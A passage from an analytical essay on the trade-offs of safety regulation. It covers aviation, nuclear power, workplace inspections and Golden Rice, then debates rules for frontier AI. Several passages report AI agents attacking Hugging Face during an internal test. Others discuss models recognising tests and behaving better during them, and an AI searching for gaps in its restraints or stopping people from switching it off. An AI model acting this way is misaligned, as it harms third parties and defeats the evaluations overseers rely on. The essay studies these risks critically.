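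Later research has been more favorable to seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, compared American states as they passed laws requiring people to wear belts. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and it found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless. Anti-lock brakes did worse in a well-known trial in Munich, where taxis with them crashed about as often as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. One likely explanation is that drivers feel better brakes working every day and learn to rely on them, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

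*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, assumes that AI threatens human existence and argues that safety measures may increase the danger. If an AI system will eventually fail whatever anyone does, and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, then safety measures that only postpone the failure give developers time to build something more dangerous. Similarly, if a climber's rope is bound to break, the longer it holds, the higher the climber will be when it does.

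The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but they are very strong. Air brakes prevented many accidents altogether, and even in 1907, when trains were much heavier, a railway worker was less likely to die on the job than in 1893. The argument applies best to safeguards that handle everyday failures well and rare, severe ones badly, because good everyday performance persuades people to trust a system with more.

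### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

A regulator can control how much added safety users may trade for other benefits. From 1953, American rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Two-engine aircraft crossing the North Atlantic had to take a longer route near Greenland and Iceland, while four-engine aircraft could fly straight across. Two engines use less fuel and need less maintenance than four, so airlines wanted the limit raised.

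In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to let qualifying airlines fly approved twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. The rules became known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations. The main test was how often a type of engine had shut down in flight. The FAA set the maximum rate at about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180 minutes. Rules issued in 2007 allowed longer diversions with a maximum rate of 0.01.

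A simple calculation shows why the limits fall as the distances grow. Let *λ* be the number of shutdowns per engine per hour, *T* the length of the flight and *D* the longest diversion, both in hours. The chance that one of the two engines stops during the flight is about 2*λT*. The chance that the other then stops on the way to the airport is at most about *λD*. The chance of losing both is therefore roughly

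*P* = 2*λ*²*TD*

Because *λ* is squared, halving the engine failure rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk. The table gives *P* for a ten-hour flight at each diversion limit, up to the 330 minutes that the FAA approved for the Boeing 787 in 2014.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
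| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

An airline that met the standard for 180 minutes could fly further from land than one that met the standard for 120, and still run about a quarter of the risk. Flying further used up some of the improvement in safety, because the same engines kept within 60 minutes of an airport would have brought the risk down to 1 in 125 million. But the FAA decided how much of the improvement the airline could use to fly further.

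The formula assumes that the two engines fail independently, but sometimes they don't. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people aboard developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew didn't recognise the leak and opened a valve that let fuel from the intact side flow into it, and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived. ETOPS rules try to prevent some shared failures, for example by discouraging airlines from having the same mechanic work on both engines during one visit, since the mechanic might make the same mistake on both.

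Boeing wanted 180-minute approval for its 777 from the day it entered service in 1995, before airlines had any record of flying it. It got the approval by adding tests, including running an engine on the ground through 3,000 simulated flights. Twin-engine jets gradually took over most long routes, and in 2011 Airbus ended production of the four-engine A340.

ETOPS is probably the best example of a company gaining permission by proving safety, and it worked because the FAA could refuse. An airline that could prove its engines reliable was allowed to fly a shorter route that its rivals could not. American AI developers need no such approval, so they gain no comparable right by offering better proof of safety. Buyers such as banks and hospitals may still demand proof, but each must decide for itself what proof to accept.

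A sceptic can also object that people remember twin-engine jets because they succeeded, and that a good safety record does not always lead to wide use. The *Savannah*, an American cargo ship with a nuclear reactor, carried passengers and freight in the 1960s without a reactor accident. Some ports still refused to admit it, and the government took it out of service in the early 1970s because it cost too much to run.

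### What happened to American reactors after 1979

Nuclear companies on land had also lost public trust. Support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. David Victor credits the institute with gains in safety and profit, but he gave no figures for them in the L.A. Times.

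The institute sends a team of about twenty people, some of them from rival operators, to each power station roughly every two years. They spend about two weeks watching the crew run the control room, carry out maintenance and handle simulated emergencies, then give the managers a confidential report and a score from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives of all the companies hear how each station scored, so a poor result embarrasses an executive in front of his peers. It can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer uses the scores in setting premiums.

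American reactors later improved by both measures that Victor mentions. In 1980 an average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The average capacity factor, which is the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce by running at full power all year, rose from 56.3% in 1980 to 88.1% in 2000, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that meant going from 4.9 to 7.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

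An unplanned shutdown harms both safety and output, since it puts sudden stress on the plant and stops it selling electricity. But fewer shutdowns explain only a small part of the extra output. If each one lasted two days, seven would take up 14 days, or about 4% of the year, whereas the capacity factor rose by almost 32 percentage points. Operators gained much of the rest by refuelling less often and more quickly.

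The timing also makes it hard to give the institute the credit. The capacity factor was still only 57.4% in 1987, when the institute was more than seven years old. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had tightened its rules and ordered changes that kept reactors shut while crews carried them out. Some companies also closed their worst reactors in the late 1980s and 1990s, which raised the average, so the objection about survivors applies to the statistics themselves.

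Peer pressure alone had little effect at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised its managers for years before the regulator found operators asleep on duty in March 1987 and ordered the station to shut. The institute then wrote to the company's directors, and the company's top executives left, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute. In his Live Science article, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj accordingly recommends that AI companies inspect each other only if a government can enforce the results.

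Catherine Hausman found a better way to test whether owners who want more output neglect safety. Around 2000, local utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity on the market and kept the profit from every extra hour a reactor ran. Some officials feared that these companies would neglect safety.

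*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how each reactor changed after its sale with how reactors that stayed with their utilities changed over the same years. This removes the effect of industry-wide improvements. After the sales, the reactors produced more electricity with no increase in unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator or workers' radiation exposure, and some of these fell. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) puts the gain in output at about 10%, mostly from shorter shutdowns.

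These results are good evidence that everyday safety and output can improve together, even under owners who care mainly about output. They are weaker evidence about meltdowns, because no American reactor had one during the period and Hausman could count only lesser events. A new owner bears much of the cost of a shutdown, but federal law limits what it would have to pay the public after a very large accident. The regulator also kept inspectors at every station, whoever owned it.

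### Inspections chosen by lot

In all these cases, either somebody chose which companies to study or the companies chose themselves. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012). California's workplace safety agency had inspected randomly chosen employers in dangerous industries. The economists compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the selection was random, a later difference between the groups is unlikely to be because the inspected employers were better managed to begin with.

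The study measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, which injured employees make on their employer's insurance. It did not rely on employers' own injury logs because an inspection may prompt employers to keep fuller records, which would make injuries appear to rise. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimated saving to employers and workers was roughly $355,000 per inspection over five years. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

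Many of these employers must have been below the trade-off curve, since they became safer without any detectable loss. Safety was compatible with business success there, but Russell's or Zuckerberg's comparison would suggest that customers also reward safer firms, and the inspected firms did not detectably sell more. With only 409 pairs, the study could also have missed a modest effect on jobs or sales in either direction.

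As with the air brake, the savings raise the question of why employers had not already made the improvements. Part of the answer may be that injured workers bear much of the harm themselves, in pain and in lost wages that insurance does not fully replace. Managers may also not have noticed a missing machine guard until an inspector pointed it out, and a visit can correct that kind of oversight cheaply.

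The employers who were not inspected still had to obey the same safety rules as those who were. Levine and his colleagues therefore measured what happens when the government enforces existing rules. To find out what the rules themselves cost, they would have needed a group of employers exempt from them.

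## The view that safety rules can cost more than they save

The Californian inspections made workplaces safer at no detectable cost, but critics of safety regulation mostly object to the rules themselves. They argue that a rule can use up money that would have saved more lives elsewhere, or keep a life-saving product from people who need it. If they are right, a safety rule can make a technology less useful and also make people less safe.

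### Victims nobody can name

Suppose a regulator approves a new food that kills 100 people. Their families can sue, reporters can interview them, and the official who signed the approval may lose his job. If he instead delays a food that would have saved 1,000 people, they die of illnesses they already had, and their families cannot know that an earlier approval would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too much. In an 1850 essay, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished between the effects of a law that people see and those they do not.

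This argument predicts which way regulators will err, but not by how much. It also assumes that a product's victims are easy to identify, which is true of a plane crash but not of most pollution. Leukaemia caused by benzene looks like any other leukaemia, so its victims are as hard to identify as the people who die waiting for a delayed product. The company behind a delayed product also usually has money and a strong reason to complain. The bias towards delay is probably greatest where a product can kill suddenly and in public.

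### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks is itself a source of safety. He compared anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which means learning from harm after it happens and recovering from it. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky explained that anticipation works only if somebody knows what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making something else worse. Resilience needs wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can also use against dangers that nobody foresaw.

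Wildavsky had made part of this case four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to American Scientist, he objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, he wrote, and its makers correct the faults as they gain experience, so they find fewer faults if they run fewer trials. To prove that no harm will occur, they must rule out one imagined danger after another, which is extremely expensive. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

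Bans can also backfire directly. As Contemporary Thinkers summarises his argument, banning a slightly toxic chemical that has long been in use may lead people to replace it with one scientists know much less about.

Wildavsky's other main argument was that wealth makes people safer. He wrote in *Richer is Safer* (1980) that in the hundred years to 1970, nearly every increase in wealth came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease. A 1981 version cited British data showing higher death rates at every age among people with lower incomes. The Econlib article quotes the lawyer Peter Huber as saying that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces the risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

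The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepted much of this but thought that Wildavsky had inferred too much from the historical trend. Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, new things must prevent more harm than they cause. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often because governments pay for public health monitoring. Government prevention, which Wildavsky distrusted, therefore produces part of the safety that comes with wealth.

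### The price of a year of life

Economists compare safety measures by their cost per year of life saved. If a $1 million crash barrier saves two people who would each have lived another 40 years, it costs $12,500 per year of life saved.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At these medians, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 147 through medical care.

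The figures also differed greatly between regulators. The median for measures under the Environmental Protection Agency was $7.6 million, but for those under the Federal Aviation Administration it was only $23,000, close to the figure for medicine. Strict safety rules can therefore be good value, and the aviation agency, which Amodei wants to copy, did well by this test.

In a 1996 follow-up, Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on better-chosen measures. Opponents of regulation took this figure as the number of people killed each year by bad rules. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling answered in 2002 that the great majority of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so cancelling them would have freed no money.

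The method's results also depend on what analysts count. A life-year total leaves out nonfatal illness and damage to wildlife. Analysts also usually give future years less weight. At the 5% annual rate that Tengs and colleagues used, a year of life saved 20 years from now counts as 0.38 of a year saved today. A rule against a slow carcinogen then appears 2.7 times as expensive per life-year as a rule that costs the same and saves the same number of years immediately.

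A bolder calculation asks how much regulatory spending causes a death by making people poorer. Suppose people cut their spending on health and safety by a fraction *m* of every dollar they lose, and every *V* dollars of such spending would have saved one life. A rule that costs *C* dollars then causes *mC*/*V* deaths, so the cost that causes one death is

*C* = *V*/*m*

If *V* is $10 million and *m* is 0.1, one person dies for every $100 million spent. James Broughel and Kip Viscusi put the figure at about $109 million in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021). In 1999, Viscusi and two other economists had estimated only $15 million, partly because they counted the extra smoking and drinking that go with low incomes. In 1991 a federal judge, citing work by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, wrote that $7.5 million might be enough to cause one death.

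According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky thought that a rule should at least save more people than it kills. A rule that costs $60 million and saves one life would fail this test with Keeney's figure, because it would cause eight deaths. It would pass with Broughel and Viscusi's figure, because it would cause about half a death, or less after correcting for inflation.

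All these estimates depend on the assumption that lower income causes worse health. But sickness also lowers income, and education may improve both income and health. The calculation also treats the cost of a rule as lost, although some of it becomes wages for the people who make the filters and guards. These are reasons to distrust any single figure, but they don't refute the general point that a rule will do more harm than good if it is expensive enough.

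### Golden Rice

Rice is the main food of many poor families in Asia, but white rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year because they lack the vitamin, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had added genes from a daffodil and a bacterium to rice so that the grain made beta-carotene, which turned it yellow.

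Farmers waited more than twenty years for permission to grow Golden Rice commercially. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted it as safe to eat in 2017 and 2018, and the Philippines did so in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting. A network of farmers and scientists, Greenpeace and others then challenged the permit in court. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals cited conflicting scientific views and revoked the permit until the government agencies submitted proof of safety. Bangladesh's rice research institute had applied for approval in 2017 and was still waiting.

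*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), by Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade. Wesseler and Zilberman also reasoned that if a government weighs costs against benefits and still withholds approval, it must believe that the costs of approval outweigh the lives saved. They estimated these perceived costs for India at no less than $199 million a year and used that figure as a measure of the opposition's influence.

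The estimate treats the rice as available from the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, have argued that it wasn't ready then. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and the laboratory that bred later versions for Asia acknowledged that they yielded less than ordinary rice in trials. Indian scientists reported in 2017 that when they bred the new genes into a popular local variety, the plants were pale and stunted because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. Farmers would not have wanted those plants even if regulators had approved them.

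The benefits are also uncertain. In an earlier study, Alexander Stein and colleagues calculated that Golden Rice would reduce India's burden of vitamin A deficiency by 59% under optimistic assumptions and 9% under pessimistic ones. Other remedies exist too. In the Philippines, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, although it later rose again.

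The science writer Ed Regis, in *Golden Rice* (2019), also blames regulation for some of the technical delay, because researchers needed permits to move seeds between countries or plant them outdoors. He is probably right that the rules slowed the breeding. The case is good evidence that caution can lead to deaths, but the figure of 1.4 million is a poor estimate of how many, because it attributes to the opponents years of delay in which there was no good rice to plant.

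### The argument applied to AI in 2026

In an interview about how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, Sam Altman said that the world should accept some bad things. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff" with AI, as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. He also rejected the idea of avoiding the risks by having one San Francisco laboratory hold the technology and hand out its benefits, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). But he rejects extreme risks such as a serious loss of control over AI, Tasneem Kanchwala reports in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*, and he agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced systems. His position resembles Wildavsky's in favoring trial and error for ordinary misuse and prevention for catastrophe.

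"The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang said in September, as quoted by Business Today. At the same conference he called safety a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did want a company to pause if it was losing control of its AI or doubted that a product was safe. Unlike Wildavsky, who claims that rules do harm, Huang claims that they are unnecessary, and his claim depends on the market incentives that he and Mark Zuckerberg describe.

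Zuckerberg claims that rules do harm. In an essay in August he wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could "add significant risk to American leadership", as quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He preferred close cooperation between companies and the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). He gave no figure for the added risk. A month matters a lot if the American lead is only a few weeks, as he suggests it can be, and much less if the lead is a year. The following month he cited his own company's much longer delay of Muse as an example of responsible conduct. The two positions are compatible, because one company's pause leaves other American companies free to continue, but he evidently thinks some delays are justified.

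President Trump also cited competition with China, saying on 14 September that the United States already had guardrails for AI and that China would benefit from doubts about AI's development, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. Infostart reports that he thinks law enforcement and the justice system already provide sufficient protection. In June he had ordered a review of advanced models before their release, but he made it voluntary, and his officials missed their own 1 August deadline for announcing the details. He later praised the accord that the technology executives signed as "tremendous self-policing", the L.A. Times reported.

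Dario Amodei, who wants binding rules for AI itself, applies the argument about delay to AI-designed medicines. He wants drug agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept, for example, computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. He is stricter about AI because he expects its dangers to be new and to emerge very quickly. Drug regulators have long experience of how medicines fail, and a trial exposes a limited number of patients who have agreed to take part.

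### Which errors people can learn from

Trial and error improves safety only if somebody survives the error and can correct it. Suppose each new technology carries a 1% chance of a disaster from which society cannot recover. The chance of surviving 100 such technologies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People would have no warning from experience, because every trial before the disaster would look like a success.

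Wildavsky's own theory allowed for this. He wrote in 1979 that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He even said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relied on one source would have no alternative if that source failed.

Wildavsky's theory is harder to apply to a technology that is poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. According to Short, Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Frontier AI meets neither condition, which would favour trial and error, but the size of the possible harm favours prevention. Amodei mentions a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. One partial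 answer is Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses", which Short quotes with approval. A company could release a model to a few users and study its failures before millions of people depend on it. Most users would have to wait a while for the model, and the approach works only for failures that stay small when the trial is small.

Short also objected on grounds of fairness, because Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. Short thought people were unlikely to accept vague future benefits as compensation for "the errors of others". Altman defends the agency of people who use AI, but the victim of an AI-assisted scam did not choose how the AI was used. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of error Wildavsky thought society could learn from, but Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in another company's test.

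In 2008 researchers fed Golden Rice to Chinese schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified, and a journal retracted the resulting paper in 2015 because of doubts about consent. But people harmed by a delay have often not agreed to it either. Philippine farmers who distrusted the rice could challenge it in court, while the children who might have gone blind without it had no say in how long they waited.

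## How AI differs from aircraft, reactors and medicines

Regulators wrote the rules for aircraft, reactors and medicines with particular machines and substances in mind. Some critics think similar rules would be too strict for AI developers, because a general-purpose model is more like electricity than like an airliner. Others think they would be too weak, because engineers can study a crashed aircraft and fix the next one, whereas a capable enough AI system might leave nobody alive to learn from its failure.

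### A model without a fixed use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such rules are too demanding. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, and think people can keep control of it without drastic new laws.

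Much of their case rests on examples like phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write her a persuasive message. A marketing department might ask for the same two things. The harm lies in how the criminal combines the answers, and the model has no information about that, so a model strict enough to stop him would also refuse the marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, which compared such a model to "an overzealous censor". They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would defend against biological weapons by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment.

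If they are right, nobody can certify a model as safe in general, but a regulator can certify a medical device that contains one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that rules of this kind already impose strong "speed limits" on AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection.

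The sepsis tool fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because existing rules did not keep it out of hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their prediction that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI and their claim that people can control it without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very fast adoption would make regulation harder, and recommend closely monitoring how quickly adoption happens.

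*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their earlier essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product built on it. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents were taking part in an internal test and there was no medical device or trading system for a specialist regulator to inspect. Hugging Face could have had better defences, but relying on them puts the burden of another company's mistake on the victim.

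Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation as such, and they call the choice between regulating AI and spreading its benefits a false one. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on how criminals actually use AI. Like Wildavsky, they put resilience first, because they doubt that anyone can identify the risks in advance. They note on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that the harms of chatbot companions surprised most people, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

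### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the usual safety rules are far too lax for AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares AI with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, all fields where capable engineers often fail.

Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reproduce every condition it will face in space or reach it to make repairs after launch. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave thrust in imperial units and another's expected metric ones, a mistake somebody could have corrected in minutes on the ground.

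The difficulty with reactors is how quickly their power can rise. In a typical water-cooled reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going appear seconds late. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, and the power takes most of a minute to double. If each generation is 1% larger, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can double dozens of times a second. A difference of less than one percentage point therefore determines whether operators have time to react.

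In computer security, engineers also face an opponent. A programmer may ignore an input that would almost never occur by chance, but an attacker will look for exactly that input. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system with its own aims to similarly search for gaps in its restraints.

Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would combine all these difficulties. While a system is too weak to overpower people, developers can find its faults and retrain it. Once it is strong enough, one remaining fault could be fatal, and the developers will have tried their methods only on weaker systems. A certificate based on those trials would be little evidence that the stronger system is safe, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of more capable AI.

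Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Nobody would let a robot run a factory if it had stolen paperclips when told to fetch them quickly. The incidents of 2026 partly support them, since AI agents caused small harms before any large one, and developers could study what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such warnings occur, but they doubt that a repair that works on a system people can still switch off will also work on one that can stop them from doing so. Their argument depends on how closely the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, which nobody can yet measure. It also depends on AI becoming able to overpower humanity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative.

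### Nuclear language without nuclear practice

Heidy Khlaaf accuses AI companies of borrowing the nuclear industry's vocabulary while avoiding its practices. She has worked on safety audits of nuclear power plants and as a systems safety engineer at OpenAI, according to Weihe in *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

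In a 2023 essay for TIME, Khlaaf contrasted Sam Altman's call for a nuclear-style licensing agency with his complaint that the European Union's AI Act would be "over-regulating". Together, the two positions seemed to imply that future models would be as dangerous as reactors but that current models hardly needed rules. Nuclear engineers do not separate large and small dangers in this way, because small failures can combine into a large one. They regulate every part of a plant, down to the concrete. Khlaaf concluded that a company that cannot prevent today's minor harms has little reason to think it could prevent a catastrophe.

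Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend the charge to the use of technical terms, which they call "safety revisionism". In nuclear engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the operator then writes a safety case to show that the plant stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by describing a target for a model's robustness that is "set based on a safety case", so the developer's own safety case helps determine the standard it should be judged against.

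Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. Engineers can turn such a decision into a requirement for each protective device. At the strictest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, a device may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They found no comparable figure in the AI companies' frameworks, in which the companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but do not define the term.

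Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think nobody can assess a system's safety without knowing what it is for. They compare a general-purpose model to a "generic" vehicle, which no aviation authority would certify. But they conclude that a company must prove a model safe for each dangerous use before anyone adopts it, and they are especially worried about military uses.

Khlaaf's criticism of vocabulary is persuasive, and Anthropic's draft bill, which set its own threshold for a catastrophe, is a more recent example of the problem. Her dismissal of autonomous AI as speculation is less persuasive now. *Safety Co-Option* appeared in April 2025, and by the following summer AI agents had attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

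Khlaaf's institute, AI Now, also worries that AI may weaken nuclear safety. Technology companies want reactors to power their data centres, and the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that these companies' investments in nuclear suppliers could create conflicts of interest and lead regulators to tolerate more radiation risk.

### What engineers can specify and calculate

An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that its makers expect in service. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for a model that will attempt almost any task. This favours certifying particular uses of a model over certifying the whole model. Drug regulators already approve medicines for particular illnesses, although doctors may prescribe them for others. The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot, because anyone can put it to medical use by asking about a symptom.

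AI also has no theory like the one that lets a bridge designer calculate when a beam will break. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that each further stage of training or filtering makes it harder to tell why a model did something. Without such a theory, nobody can justify a precise claim such as a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster. But people used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained how it worked in 1971, and a drug company must run trials even if it does not understand its drug. Ignorance about AI is likewise a reason to test models more and release them gradually.

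The speed of development makes testing expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

and this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A computer can run 30,000 trials quickly, but the trials must resemble real use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A company that releases a new version every few months would have to repeat the work each time, or argue that the old results still apply.

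That argument has failed before in aviation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing put a new flight-control subsystem into its 737 MAX and cited its good record in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. Frequent new versions make strict rules more burdensome, but they also give a regulator more reason to examine each change. A rule could require full tests only when a new version gains important abilities or permissions.

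### Attackers and identical copies

Aircraft designers mostly plan for hazards such as bad weather and worn parts, whereas some users of AI models deliberately look for the weakest point. Suppose that one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will probably never make that request, but a criminal whose program tries a million different ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals will succeed. This strengthens the case for safeguards and for testers who attack a model as criminals would. Relying on a single approval is harder to justify, because attackers keep inventing methods after the test is over. Airlines face the same problem with hijackers, and they use locked cockpit doors and passenger screening as well as safe aircraft.

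Copies of a model share its weaknesses, much as both engines of an aircraft can have the same fault if one mechanic makes the same mistake on each. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail each day, and staff can deal with them. If they all have the same flaw and encounter the same trigger, all 1,000 will fail together on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm the staff.

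This difference strengthens the case for strict rules on widely used models, but Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from it. They fear that licences would leave the world dependent on a few AI models and vulnerable in the same way as in the 2000s, when computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The risk is real if only the largest companies can afford to comply. A shared design also has an advantage, since a company that runs its model on its own computers can repair or withdraw every copy at once. It cannot do so once others have downloaded the model, so the case for requiring proof of safety before release is stronger for models that are published for download.

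### Tests that cause harm or mislead

OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, which strengthens the case for strict rules but weakens the case for applying them only at release. Reactors are a better guide here than medicines, because a nuclear operator needs permission before it loads fuel, whether or not it has sold any electricity. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl happened during a safety test. In aviation, investigators publish what they learn from a crash. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asked OpenAI for "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. Unlike in aviation, OpenAI could largely decide for itself in 2026 how much to disclose.

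An AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which a bridge cannot do. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly until they ended, and regulators took years to discover this. In an AI model, such behaviour could arise from training without anyone intending it.

Deception is probably the most serious difference, because more testing is the remedy for most of the other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. Those methods may well improve, but until they do, a model may pass a test only because it recognised the test, which greatly weakens the argument that badly behaved systems will fail their early trials. A regulator would then need other kinds of evidence,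 such as monitoring in real use, and would need to limit what a system can do in case the tests were wrong.

### Accidents without a broken part

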